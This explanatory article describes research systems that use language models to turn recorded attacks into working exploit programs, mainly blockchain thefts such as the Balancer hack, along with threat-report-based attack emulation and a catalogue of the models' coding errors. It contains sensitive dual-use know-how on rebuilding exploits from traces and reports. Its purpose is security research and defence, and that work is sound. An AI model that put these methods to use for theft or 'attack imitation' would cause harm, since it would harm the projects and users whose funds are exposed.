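# Using language models to turn observed cyberattacks into working exploit code

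## What does it mean to rebuild an attack from its record?

Some attacks on computer systems leave a record so complete that an investigator can write a program that repeats the attack in a test environment, where nobody loses anything. Specialists have long done this by hand. In 2026, research groups began to publish systems that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do most of the work. The best-documented of these systems reproduce thefts from blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run.

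A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owners did not intend. An exploit is a program, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that an attack works, and it normally runs only in a test environment. An observed attack is one that has already happened and left a record.

### An attack on a smart contract

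The targets are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, describes their logic as "if this then that" and their code as unchangeable after creation. Exchanges, lenders and other financial services that run on such contracts are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Because the contract itself holds the money, a mistake in its rules can be enough for an attacker to empty it.

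Balancer is an exchange of this kind. Users deposit tokens in pools, and traders swap one token for another at a price the contract calculates. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained many of these pools. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), an analysis by Certora, a security firm that had worked with Balancer for four years, attributes the attack to a rounding error. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the contract rounded that amount down instead of up before calculating the payment, so the trader paid slightly too little. The difference is negligible in a full pool, so the attackers first drew the pools down to very low balances, which made the error large relative to the sums involved. They then swapped back and forth many times.

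Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, traced the flaw to code changes from 2021. Four audit firms had reviewed parts of the code, and the developers had written in a comment that they expected the rounding to have minimal effect. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at "more than $100M" across nine networks. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts it at about $130 million, including losses at two projects that had copied Balancer's code.

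### What the ledger keeps and what it lacks

Every transaction in that attack is still on the public ledger. For each one, the blockchain stores a receipt that lists events such as token transfers. Abdelaziz and Ali (2026) note in *TxBench*, a collection of verified attack transactions, that the receipt omits the internal calls from one contract to another, where the attack takes place. To see those calls, an investigator runs the transaction again and logs each step. The resulting record is called an execution trace. The rerun needs the balances, code and stored data of every contract involved, plus the effects of all earlier transactions in the same block. A computer that keeps the chain's whole history can supply these for any past transaction, according to *EVM Tracing*, the documentation for Geth, a common Ethereum program.

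Traces are exact but very long. In *From Transactions to Exploits*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300 attacks and found that the average trace contained over 770,000 instructions and involved 17 contracts, with more than 1,700 calls between them. One theft of about $737,000 from a project called WebkeyDAO took 132 million instructions. Keeping only the calls between contracts cut that to roughly 5,000 entries, which is still a lot for a person to read.

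The attackers' source code is missing. In over 90% of the incidents that Su and colleagues studied, the attackers carried out the theft through a contract they had put on the chain themselves, and the chain holds only its compiled, machine-level form. They estimate that about 99% of all on-chain contracts have no published source. A decompiler, which turns machine-level code back into readable code, recovers part of the logic. But the programmer's own names and comments are gone, and many values stay unresolved because they depend on what happened during the run. In 56% of the attacks in *SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi incidents, the attacker's compiled code was on the chain before the first harmful transaction.

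The record also doesn't identify the attackers. Accounts on a blockchain are strings of characters, and people who plan a theft are careful about where their starting money comes from. Thuo (2025), in *Balancer Protocol hack*, reported on the day of the Balancer attack that one of the wallets involved had received its funds through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes coins to hide their origin.

Preparatory steps are easier to miss. Before the theft, an attacker may fund an account, deploy a contract, or give one contract permission to spend another's tokens. The ledger records these steps, but nothing there marks them as part of the attack, and incident write-ups often omit them. Su and colleagues found that some rebuilt programs failed because they started from the conditions that existed before the attacker's preparation.

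A write-up of an attack can omit even the transactions that took most of the money. Abdelaziz and Ali compared two public databases on the 2023 attack on the lender Euler Finance. One listed six transactions and a loss of $200 million. The other listed a loss of $197 million but only one transaction, which had taken $8.7 million. Across all incidents, the two databases cited 1,850 transactions, of which 10.6% appeared in both. The ledger reliably records what each transaction did, but people decide which transactions make up "the attack", and anyone who rebuilds an attack from its record relies on that judgement.

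### Two hours and 44 minutes

The ledger also doesn't record which rule failed, and finding out can take hours. In the Balancer case, *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the first malicious transactions at 07:46 UTC. Automated monitors raised alerts within minutes, but a correct explanation of the cause came at 10:30, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first transactions.

In between, and for some time after, the wrong explanation circulated. Thuo reported that two security firms, Decurity and PeckShield, blamed faulty access control, meaning that the contract had not properly checked who was entitled to withdraw. A third firm, BlockSec, then pointed to rounding. At 10:12, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) still gave only a likely cause. The Record's *More than $100 million stolen in exploit of Balancer DeFi protocol* and an explainer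 by the security firm Halborn both reported the access-control explanation. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) notes that Balancer's preliminary report later confirmed the rounding error.

The mistake was understandable. According to CertiK, the attackers used the swaps to inflate the balance that Balancer credited to them, then took the money out through the withdrawal function that the early analyses blamed. The withdrawals came in separate transactions, according to ForkLog's summary of the developers' account. An analyst who started with those transactions would have seen the withdrawal function at work and no rounding. This is probably how the error arose, though none of the firms that made it has said so in these accounts.

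The interval of 2 hours and 44 minutes slightly understates the defenders' delay. It ends at 10:30 UTC, when Certora's staff identified the cause, according to Certora's own timeline. They told Balancer at 12:15, about four and a half hours after the attack began. Other contracts with the same flaw stayed exposed in the meantime, and Wang and colleagues argue that the false explanation hindered the people trying to protect them.

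### Why researchers study this on blockchains

A company that suffers a break-in usually keeps its logs private, and outsiders cannot restore its machines to their state just before the attack. A blockchain's record, by contrast, is public, and anyone can make a forked chain, a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. Programmers routinely use these copies to test new code on real data without touching the live network, as Foundry's *Fork Testing*, the manual of a popular testing tool, describes. An investigator can fork the chain just before the theft, run a candidate program, and see whether the money moves. The same program on the same copy gives the same result every time.

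Not every theft suits this treatment. Wang and colleagues restrict their system, TxRay, to what they call "anyone-can-take" opportunities: attacks that a person with no special privileges could have carried out using public information and the contracts' ordinary interfaces. Their definition fixes the state of the chain at a given block and asks whether some sequence of transactions leads from there to a state that meets one of two conditions. The first is profit. If V is the value of everything in the attacker's account, then

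V(after) − V(before) − fees > 0.

The second covers damage without profit, such as assets that become permanently unusable, so long as anyone can check the damage from public data.

Phishing and stolen passwords fall outside that definition. When a thief uses the owner's secret key, the ledger shows an ordinary payment, and no contract has a flaw to reproduce. Of the 1,012 attacks that Abdelaziz and Ali verified, 166 were key thefts, and 121 of those were plain transfers that could not be distinguished from legitimate ones in any trace. Such cases can account for most of the money lost. DefiLlama, which tracks crypto thefts, counted 372 incidents and $8.8 billion in losses in 2026 up to 28 November, but $6.4 billion of that came from a single incident at the exchange Binance, a conventional company that holds its customers' coins. Annual loss totals therefore don't show how much crime this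 method could help explain.

A forked chain also lacks the rival traders who race to get into the same block on the live network. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that existing test sets rarely include such competition, failed attempts, or transactions that traders submit through private channels. A program that succeeds on the forked chain shows that the attack was possible at that moment, but not that it would have won the race on the live network.

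### Copying an attack and rebuilding it

Su and colleagues, whose system is called TracExp, define rebuilding an attack as using its trace to write a program in readable source code that reproduces the attack's behaviour and its unintended transfers of assets on a suitable copy of the chain. Wang and colleagues add that the program should run from a fresh account with no privileges. Resending the attacker's own transaction on a forked chain is easier and also moves the money, but it only reruns the attacker's compiled contract, so the investigator learns nothing new.

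Language models are good at writing code, but the code is not always correct. A model may hallucinate, producing output that looks plausible but is false or unsupported by the input. The resulting program may contain a syntax fault, an error that stops it from compiling, or show semantic drift, which means that it runs but does something different from the recorded attack. Both systems therefore run the model's code, report failures back to the model and have it revise the code, a cycle known as a verification loop. An automatic rule, the success check, decides whether a run reproduced the attack. TxRay assigns these jobs to a set of agents, which are language models that work in steps, using tools and reacting to the results.

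### Other places to start

A person or a model can write an exploit from a recorded attack, among other sources. The advantage of using a recorded attack is that it is known to have worked, and the exact amounts involved are known too. The difficulty is recovering the attack's code and working out why it succeeded.

Someone who starts from a written report instead has an explanation in plain language, but it may be wrong. *PoCo* (2025) describes an agent that takes a contract and an auditor's description of a flaw, then writes a proof of concept for the auditor to check by hand. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SmartPoC*, did something similar with 545 audit findings and confirmed 64 bugs, at an average cost of three cents. Public write-ups of real attacks, like Certora's on Balancer, can also be a starting point, though several write-ups on 3 November were mistaken.

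A published fix reveals less than a record of an attack. It shows which lines the developers changed, but a reader has to work out what was wrong with the old ones. Users are exposed during the patch gap, the time between the fix's publication and its installation on their machines. A warning without details contains even less information, but may still be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. In August 2023 Balancer announced a vulnerability without giving details, and attacks began five days later. More than three weeks after the announcement, the company had not published an in-depth analysis, so BlockSec worked out the flaw, mainly from one of the attack transactions.

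The last starting point is the vulnerable code alone, with no report that a flaw exists or where it is. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026), a study of attack detection, contrasts source code, which contains the logic by which a contract checks requests, with transaction records, which contain the outcomes. A1, an earlier system that Su and colleagues use for comparison, starts from the vulnerable contract's code, and its developers had to drop two cases because no source was available. TracExp needs no source code, because the trace exists whether or not anyone published the program.

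### Why defenders want working programs

A proof of concept can test a theory of how an attack worked. If somebody had written one based on the access-control theory on the morning of 3 November, it should have failed on a forked chain, which would have been evidence against the theory. Developers can use a working proof of concept to test a fix and to look for the same flaw in other contracts. Researchers need these programs too. *CyberChainBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find, exploit and repair flaws in contracts, started with 690 reproductions of real attacks from DeFiHackLabs, a volunteer archive, and kept 541. The programs can also be used for attack imitation, which means copying someone else's observed attack for one's own gain or to rescue the funds first.

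In January 2026, Su and colleagues estimated that about half of real incidents had no public proof of concept. Their own data set has 321 attacks on two blockchains between January 2024 and July 2025, and 145 of them, or 45%, had none. They gathered those 145 cases from security firms' alerts, and the share depends on that method, so it is a rough estimate. According to Wang and colleagues, most other public trackers offer only short summaries, without the steps a reader would need to check them. They also found that the DeFiHackLabs programs vary in quality. About a quarter had the real attacker's addresses written into them, which makes them closer to copies of the attacks than reconstructions.

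The shortage has since eased. A newer collection, the EVM Hack Registry, extends the volunteer archive, and in November 2026 Abdelaziz and Ali counted 932 incidents in the registry, each with a proof of concept. It is still far from complete. Of the 1,850 attack transactions they gathered, 780 appeared only in BlockSec's library, although some of these may be further transactions from incidents the registry covers.

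## How do published systems get from the record to a program?

TracExp and TxRay both start from the identifier of an attack transaction and produce a test program that runs on a forked chain. TracExp does nearly all of the analysis with conventional software, in a fixed order, and uses a language model at the end to write part of the code. TxRay gives the whole investigation to a group of agents, which must explain why the attack worked before they write a program.

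### TracExp: translating the attacker's code

TracExp first replays the attack transaction and records every instruction, along with many of the values the contracts handled, such as each call's inputs and return data.

Most of this record describes ordinary activity, such as token contracts updating balances or exchanges calculating prices. None of it needs rebuilding, since the forked chain already contains those contracts. TracExp therefore looks for the attacker's own part, starting with the contract that the attacker's transaction called, then adding any contract that this one created and any outside code that ran on its behalf. Su and colleagues found that this cut the number of instructions 21-fold, calls ninefold and contracts 13-fold. For their average trace of more than 770,000 instructions, that would leave about 37,000, in one or two contracts. The search missed some of the attacker's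 code in only three incidents, and for those TracExp called the attacker's existing contract instead of rebuilding it.

The remaining code is still machine-level, and ordinary decompilers handle it poorly. They examine a program without running it, so they have to allow for every path it might take and often cannot tell what the memory holds at a given point. Every value in a trace is exact, but the trace doesn't label a long number as an amount of money, an account or the contract's own address.

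TracExp combines the two by decompiling only the instructions that ran and attaching to each expression the value it had during the attack. The values show which path the program took and what its memory contained. The expressions preserve meaning, such as the fact that a string of characters is "this contract's own address" rather than an arbitrary constant. The output is pseudocode, which reads like a program but doesn't run. When Su and colleagues tested each component, using the recorded values halved the average running time and raised the share of attacks for which the pipeline produced a draft by about 13%.

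An alternative is to have a model turn the attacker's whole compiled contract into source code. DiSCo, an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, works roughly this way. When they tried it on 38 attacks, it decompiled only 16 of the attackers' contracts, and some of the results lacked parts of the attack.

Loops cause a further problem, because a trace lists every pass separately. In the WebkeyDAO theft, the attacker's contract repeated the same series of trades 67 times. TracExp detects such repetition and writes the steps once, with a rule for whatever changes from one pass to the next. This shortens the text the model has to process by about 55% on average, and by a factor of about 100 in extreme cases. The text for a typical attack barely shrinks, since fewer than a fifth of attacks contain heavy loops.

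TracExp translates every instruction before it folds the loops, so an attack with very long loops can exceed the time limit. One attack went through 6,000 passes and produced almost 2.8 million instructions. Of the 321 attacks, 21 timed out.

The language model comes in only after conventional software has written most of the test program. That software specifies which chain to copy and at which block, how much money the attacker needs at the start, which contracts take part, and the order in which to call them. It also adds code to measure balances before and after the attack. All of this comes from the record, so the model doesn't have to guess it. The model fills marked gaps with source code based on the pseudocode, and a verification loop tests and corrects the result. The finished programs average 132 lines, short enough for a specialist to read in one sitting.

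### TxRay: explaining the flaw first

TxRay needs only one transaction to start, and its agents look for the others. An orchestrator, which is also a language model, selects which of six specialised agents works next. The agents save their results as files in a shared folder, so later agents can check the evidence from earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues describe one TxRay investigation. On 1 January 2026 at 09:06 UTC, CertiK posted an alert about suspicious transactions involving PRXVT, a crypto project. TxRay took one transaction from the post, and a collecting agent fetched its trace and the resulting changes in balances and stored data. The attacker's contracts had no published source, so the agent decompiled them. It also retrieved the transaction histories of the accounts involved.

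An analysing agent then drafted an explanation and requested more evidence whenever the draft had a gap. It expanded the single transaction to six, covering the attacker's preparation, the theft and the exit. This stage addresses the missing preparatory steps that spoil some of the programs produced by TracExp, which assumes that its user can supply every relevant transaction.

The agent found that PRXVT paid rewards to people who deposited tokens and gave each depositor a second token as a receipt. The contract didn't update its reward records when someone transferred a receipt, so the attacker could pass the same receipt through a series of new accounts and collect a reward at each one.

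The analysing agent also checks whether the case is an "anyone-can-take" attack, and stops if it isn't. In a live trial in December 2025 and January 2026, TxRay received 24 alerts and correctly set aside the four that did not meet the definition.

Next, a challenger agent checks the draft explanation against the evidence and rejects it if it omits a step, contradicts the trace or leaves something undetermined. The PRXVT draft passed on the first attempt. In a larger test, the challenger sent back a median of one draft per case, and about 85% of its objections concerned speculative wording or facts the draft had left unknown.

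Once the explanation has passed, another agent derives success checks from it. Some are strict, such as requiring the profit to be in the same token as in the real attack. Others allow a margin, such as in the size of the profit. One check for PRXVT was that an account that had never made a deposit could claim a reward. A program that passes this check has reproduced the flaw as well as the movement of money.

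Another agent then writes the program. It must create its own accounts, funding and contracts on the forked chain instead of using the attacker's. A final agent runs the program, applies the checks and reviews the code for quality. For PRXVT, it accepted the first version at 09:52, 46 minutes after the alert.

Other cases need many more rounds. The attack on a project called Valinity depended on settings that weren't visible in the first transaction's trace. Over about 92 minutes, TxRay went through six rounds of analysis, made 18 requests for evidence and rejected two versions of the program. The attacker's code was again unpublished, and the agents treated the decompiler's output as a hint, revising their theories when the trace contradicted it.

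This approach depends on finding the right transactions, and TxRay failed on the Balancer attack. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the transactions they supplied, which came from late in the attack, after the step that triggered the flaw. The collecting agent didn't find the earlier ones. The human analysts who first blamed access control probably made a similar mistake.

### What each design leaves to the model

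TracExp's model mostly translates pseudocode into exploit code. It can misinterpret the pseudocode or write code that doesn't compile, but it doesn't determine which transaction matters, which contracts belong to the attacker or where the money went. The choice of model still affects the results. When Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 on a set of 38 attacks, the share of programs that reproduced the attack fell by about 25% with DeepSeek-R1 and about 10% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

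In TxRay, conventional tools fetch the traces and run the tests, while a language model does everything that requires judgement. Explaining the attack takes a median of 29 minutes, compared with 11 for writing the program.

Dividing the work among agents also seems to help. During the live trial, Wang and colleagues gave the same incidents to two simpler versions, each with a single agent. One received only the definition of an attack, a description of the tools and the output requirements, and it correctly explained 5 of the 20 genuine cases. The other also received the specialised agents' instructions, combined into one long set, and explained 11. The full system explained 17. Twenty cases is a small sample, but the differences are large, and the tools can't account for them because all three versions had the same ones.

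The two systems also produce different kinds of program. TracExp's program is a readable version of what the attacker's contract did in one run, and it acts as the attacker's account on the forked chain. Su and colleagues state that they don't try to identify the underlying flaw. Someone still has to read the program and work out which steps mattered, since an attacker's code can contain detours and obfuscation.

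TxRay's program tests an explanation of an attack by checking whether a new account, with new contracts, can cause the same damage by the route the explanation describes. If it can, the attack didn't depend on anything special about the attacker. Wang and colleagues measured how well TxRay's programs met this standard in 105 cases where the explanation was correct, and applied the same criteria to the volunteers' programs from DeFiHackLabs.

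| The program avoids | TxRay | DeFiHackLabs |
|---|---|---|
| the attacker's contracts | 104 of 105 | 102 of 105 |
| the attacker's addresses | 103 of 105 | 77 of 105 |
| values the attacker chose | 53 of 105 | 14 of 105 |

The last row qualifies the claim that TxRay rebuilds attacks from an understanding of the flaw, because about half of its programs still contain amounts or other settings that the attacker picked. In those cases the agents may have understood the flaw but been unable to work out the right numbers for exploiting it themselves. Another set of agents produced these scores, which is a possible weakness, although two of the researchers checked 20 cases by hand and agreed with every score.

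TracExp is more useful to an investigator who wants to know exactly what the attacker did, because it stays closer to the record and takes about four minutes. A developer who wants to know whether another contract has the same flaw needs an explanation, which TxRay provides and TracExp doesn't, although TxRay's explanation can be wrong.

Neither system relies on a written account of the attack. In the live trial, TxRay's monitor passed the agents only the transaction identifiers from posts on X, which seems wise given the Balancer case.

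### When the record is a written report

The only public record of an attack on a company network is often a written report. Security firms and government agencies publish these threat reports, which describe how a particular group broke in and what it did next. Many refer to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that assigns an identifier to each known technique, such as sending a malicious attachment. Companies use the reports for attack emulation, in which they repeat a group's known behaviour on a test network to see whether their defences detect it.

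A threat report leaves out much of what a program needs. It may mention that intruders copied passwords from a computer's memory, but repeating that step requires knowing that it needs administrator rights, how the intruders could have obtained them, and what they later did with the passwords. Any addresses and account names in the report belong to the victim and don't exist on the test network. There is also no equivalent of a forked chain, so someone has to build a network that resembles the victim's closely enough for the attack to work.

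*From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from TxRay's, describes AURORA, a system that fills these gaps with existing tools. It draws on 5,555 actions from five toolkits. A language model read the documentation for each action and recorded its preconditions (what must be true before it can run) and its effects (what becomes true afterwards). The model had to choose both from a fixed vocabulary, and AURORA discarded any action that the vocabulary couldn't describe. In a sample of 150 actions, the model's preconditions matched those of human annotators in 93% of cases, and its effects in 86%.

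The model also extracts a list of techniques from each threat report. A planner, not the model, assembles the attack, using a search method that long predates language models. Starting from a description of the test network, the planner looks for a sequence in which each action creates the conditions for later ones. It works through up to 12 stages, from first entry to final damage. If several sequences would work, it selects the one that best matches the report. AURORA then converts the sequence into a script that runs the tools.

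AURORA built attacks from 250 reports in this way, but the link between an attack and its report is fairly loose. For 50 of the reports, the researchers had AURORA build one attack with the report's guidance and another without it. On average, the guided attacks contained 16.98 of the report's techniques and the unguided ones contained 13.02. Most of the overlap therefore doesn't depend on the report, presumably because many intrusions use the same common techniques.

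A case from the same paper shows how much the planner may have to add. Little is public about the hacking group Silver Fox. Working with professional security testers, the researchers obtained three steps the group had used and labelled the conditions for each by hand. AURORA had to add nine more steps to make a complete attack. These are technically plausible, but they come from the planner, not from evidence about Silver Fox.

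Attacks that are mostly plausible filler are acceptable for AURORA's purpose, testing defences, but are of little use to someone who wants to know what happened in a particular break-in. The researchers ran AURORA's attacks against three intrusion detectors from earlier research, and all three did markedly worse than on older test data. The best identified about 48% of the malicious activity.

### Letting the model write the commands

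*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a framework that does not use the library of known actions. A language model reads a report section by section and lists the attackers' goals, leaving out details specific to the original victim. An operator supplies a written description of the test network, including its addresses, software and user accounts. The model uses the goals and this description to write a command for each step and identify which steps depend on others. Caldera, MITRE's open-source emulation platform, runs the commands, and a verification loop revises those that fail.

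The researchers used 11 reports from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which average about 31,000 words and contain file paths, web requests and some of the original commands. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that followed the reports most closely, the emulated attacks had about 27 steps each. Of these steps, 69.63% ran on the first attempt and 84.22% ran after repair. The attacks reproduced 52.48% of the techniques in the reports. For the report the researchers examined most closely, some techniques counted as missing were present in substance because the model had merged two of them into one step, but others were absent.

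All 11 attacks reached the original attackers' final goal, usually to send data out of the network. However, the researchers had made this easier by switching off the antivirus software and setting up the services that each attack needed. The model could also insert a harmless placeholder where a step was impossible, so a step that ran did not necessarily do what the attackers had done.

Choi and colleagues also compared their framework with AURORA on ten of the reports that AURORA's developers had used.

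| Average over ten reports | AURORA | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran, before any repair | 60.72% | 32.90% |
| Steps that ran, after repair | not applicable | 65.17% |
| Share of the report's techniques that the attack reproduced | 23.85% | 34.71% |
| Share of the attack's techniques that the report mentioned | 28.25% | 27.31% |

Before repair, the newer framework did far worse than AURORA. Choi and colleagues explain that AURORA selects commands already known to work, whereas their model writes each one from scratch. Their framework had also done twice as well on the Korean reports as on those in AURORA's collection. They suggest that this is because AURORA's reports, which average only about 5,600 words, give the model less detail. That is probably part of the reason, but the test network was also different, and the experiment doesn't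 separate the two effects.

The two papers disagree about what AURORA does when a step fails. Choi and colleagues write that it moves on to the next one. Wang, Li and colleagues write that it removes the failed action, replans that stage with the remaining actions, and skips the stage only if no alternative exists. AURORA doesn't rewrite the failed command, so Choi and colleagues are right that it lacks a repair step. But they ran AURORA's published attack scripts, probably without replanning, so the 60.72% figure may understate what the complete system can do.

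AURORA's own evaluation instead measured whether each attack achieved certain objectives, and found that all 250 reached a second machine on the network. An attack can do that even if many of its steps fail, so this result is compatible with the lower figure in the table.

Neither measure shows that an emulated attack matches the real one. With a blockchain theft, a researcher can compare the program's result with the exact transfers on the ledger. The two teams worked from threat reports and had no such record of the original intrusion. They could count how many steps ran and how many of the report's techniques appeared, and check which objectives the emulated attack achieved.

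## What do the models get wrong?

A rebuilt attack can fail because the language model made a mistake, because the record lacks a step that the attacker took, or because another tool gave the model a damaged value. Su and colleagues published the fullest breakdown of these failures. They ran TracExp on 321 attacks and categorized the causes of the 157 failures.

| What went wrong | Attacks | Share of all 321 |
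|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the trace ran out of time | 21 | 6.54% |
| The program never compiled | 21 | 6.54% |
| The record lacked preparatory steps | 69 | 21.50% |
| The test run itself broke down | 23 | 7.17% |
| The model couldn't correct the program's behaviour | 23 | 7.17% |

The last three rows cover all 115 programs that compiled but didn't reproduce the attack. Their percentages add up to about 36% because they are shares of all 321 attacks, not just these 115.

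### Code that doesn't compile

Syntax faults are the most common error in first drafts. Only about 20% of TracExp's programs compiled before any repair. The others had faults such as mismatched types (for example, a number where the language requires an address) or undeclared variables.

Most of these faults were easy to fix. Su and colleagues' results imply that the verification loop repaired roughly 218 of the 239 or so programs that didn't compile on the first attempt, or 91%. They write that it resolved 93% of syntax errors, but that figure appears to be the share of all programs that eventually compiled (279 of 300), including the 61 or so that needed no repair.

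In the programs that never compiled, more than 60% of the errors came from wrongly encoded parameters, the values that one contract passes to another. Su and colleagues give an example from an attack on a project called DualPool. The decompiler had dropped the zero at the front of a long value written in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses two digits for each byte. The model copied the shortened value exactly, and the compiler rejected it because it had an odd number of digits.

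The model invented nothing here, but it had little chance of restoring the missing zero. To put it in the right place, the model would have needed a description of how the contract lays out its parameters, which attackers rarely publish.

*PoCo* describes a similar compiler error with a different cause. OpenAI's o3, which had to write an exploit without exploring the project's code, needed an address for the attacker and made one up, probably as a placeholder. The address spelled "Evil", and the program didn't compile because i, l and v aren't hexadecimal digits. In the same test, Claude Sonnet and another model, GLM, reused part of the vulnerable contract without having seen all of its code. They guessed how to declare some of its functions, and their declarations conflicted with the original.

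### Code that runs but does something else

Su and colleagues found a case of semantic drift in an attack on the EXcommunity project. Solidity, the language of most smart contracts, has a built-in operation called "send" that transfers the blockchain's own currency. The attack used a custom function with the same name but different behavior. The model mistook it for the built-in operation, and the loop couldn't correct the resulting logic.

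The loop did correct a simpler case, in which the model's program sent tokens to the attacker's account at a point where the original had sent them to an exchange's pool. The pool cancelled the transaction because it hadn't received enough tokens.

EXcommunity is one of the 23 attacks in the table's last row, but misreadings don't explain all of them. Some attackers had obfuscated their contracts, for instance by calculating values from the contracts' own addresses. A rebuilt contract has a different address, so the calculation gives a different result even if the translation is accurate. In other cases, the addresses and calls in the new program's trace differed so much from those in the original that TracExp had trouble locating the fault. Su and colleagues don't say how many of the 23 attacks each problem explains.

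*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on tasks from penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In one task, each model received detailed information about a known weakness and had to write an exploit for a particular web server set up for testing. The models had no recorded attack to reproduce, but adapting a known attack to a specific target is much the same job.

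On average, 69% of the exploits were free of syntax errors, and 26% achieved the intended effect. The second figure may be too high. Yang and colleagues define it as a share of all runs, but for command-line exploits they give Alibaba's Qwen-Max 0.01 for syntax and 0.95 for effect, and an exploit that doesn't run can't succeed. Another passage in the paper suggests that the effect score covers only the exploits that ran. If so, closer to 18% of all attempts worked.

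Valid syntax was a poor guide to whether an exploit worked. Python scripts had valid syntax more often than command-line exploits (74% against 55%) but scored lower for effect (20% against 44%). Yang and colleagues suggest that command-line exploits are simpler and often have only one step.

The researchers examined the failures by hand. Nearly half of the failed exploits lacked parameters that the attack required. In one case the attack needed twelve, and GPT-4o supplied four. In about a third of the failures, the model changed or removed characters on which the attack depended. Exploits often contain encoded text or odd punctuation to get past a filter or trigger the flaw. The models seem to have "corrected" these characters as if they were errors.

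This is almost the reverse of the DualPool case, in which the model kept a wrong value. In both cases, the model handled a string of characters without identifying what each part was for. Tidying up code is useful in ordinary programming, where a strange character is usually a mistake.

Some of the other failed exploits relied on files, scripts or server addresses that didn't exist. Others used real hacking tools with invalid settings, the main cause of failure in command-line exploits. Yang and colleagues give no counts for either problem.

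TxRay's draft programs often erred in a different way, by copying too much from the original attack. Wang and colleagues found that in 64% of the cases where the system's final agent rejected a draft, the program had reused the attacker's contract, account or chosen values instead of working out its own. Another 17% of rejections came from failed success checks.

### Missing context

The largest group of TracExp's failures, 69 attacks, occurred because the public sources Su and colleagues used for the transactions omitted some of the attacker's preparation. In an attack involving the MEEKOO contract, the missing step was granting an allowance, which lets one account spend another's tokens. Without the allowance, exploit code that translates the theft perfectly can still fail when it tries to move the tokens.

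A human programmer given only the main transaction would have been missing the same step, though a good one would probably have looked for it. TxRay's agents do look for earlier transactions, so these failures are partly due to TracExp's design.

The 23 test runs that broke down have even less to do with the model. The services that supply historical blockchain data returned errors, so the testing tool couldn't simulate the attack, and some of the programs being tested may be correct.

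Many of the other failed programs were close to working. Su and colleagues sampled ten with syntax errors and ten with semantic errors and tried to repair them by hand. A syntax error took about five minutes to fix and a semantic error about 20. They could repair every program in the sample except those where the data services had failed. They conclude that the programs had captured the logic of the attacks and that the errors were in the implementation. This is probably true of most of the programs, but not of the one for EXcommunity, where they say the logic was flawed.

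*PentestEval* documents cases in which the models had the necessary information but didn't use it properly. In one task, matching known weaknesses to a given system, about half of the errors came from misread version numbers. Models placed version 5.0.20 of a web framework outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but answered correctly when it was written in words.

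The models also had to choose what to attack next. In the example Yang and colleagues describe, GPT-4o assessed each weakness separately and overlooked that an attacker had to gain access to the system before using the most powerful one. The models' priorities matched those of human experts poorly, with an average score of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is less of a problem for someone rebuilding an attack from a complete record, because the record already shows the order of the steps.

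### Wrong explanations

TracExp doesn't produce explanations of attacks, so it can't get them wrong. TxRay does, and in its main test it failed to find the correct cause of nine of 114 attacks. It gave a wrong explanation for four of them. For the other five, it either classified the case as not being an "anyone-can-take" attack or couldn't assemble the evidence to show that it was one. Wang and colleagues identify four reasons for these failures.

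Two of the nine failures involved encoded inputs. TxRay couldn't get a full and accurate description of a contract's parameters, so its agents had to interpret the raw bytes. TracExp's model also lacked this information when it failed to restore the missing zero.

In two others, DeltaPrime and the Balancer attack, TxRay started from late transactions and never found the ones that had triggered the flaw.

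In two more failures, the agents had enough evidence but didn't identify how the code's behaviour had made the attack possible. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to reason about how such financial systems are meant to work.

In the remaining three, the agents wrongly attributed the attacker's profit to features the projects had built in on purpose, such as a fee on every swap, or to the workings of the market.

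By this account, four of the nine failures began with missing or unreadable evidence, and the other five were reasoning errors. Nine cases are too few to estimate how common each type is. Reasoning errors are probably harder to notice, because they produce a complete and plausible explanation of the attack. In the live trial, TxRay wrongly explained two more thefts, from Dragun69 and Truebit, but still finished a program for each.

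### Which of these are hallucinations?

Researchers haven't settled which faults in generated code count as hallucinations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) lists five schemes for classifying them. Some group the errors by what the code conflicts with, such as the user's request or known facts, while another groups them by what happens when the code runs.

Gao, Fan and colleagues reviewed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) and proposed a common definition. A code hallucination looks correct, or at least plausible, but relies on something that is invented, doesn't exist or has no support in the context. They distinguish this from an ordinary mistake, such as misspelling the command "print". A model hallucinates when, for example, it confidently calls a square-root function that the library doesn't contain.

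They also sort hallucinations into three categories:

- **Factuality:** the code misuses a programming language or library, or assumes features that don't exist.
- **Faithfulness:** the code departs from what the user asked for.
- **Compatibility:** the code is logically correct but doesn't suit the system on which it has to run.

These categories are wider than the definition. Gao and colleagues include syntax mistakes under factuality, although they use a misspelled command as an example of an error that isn't a hallucination. Under faithfulness, they include a program that sorts a list by a different method from the one requested, which may not involve any invention.

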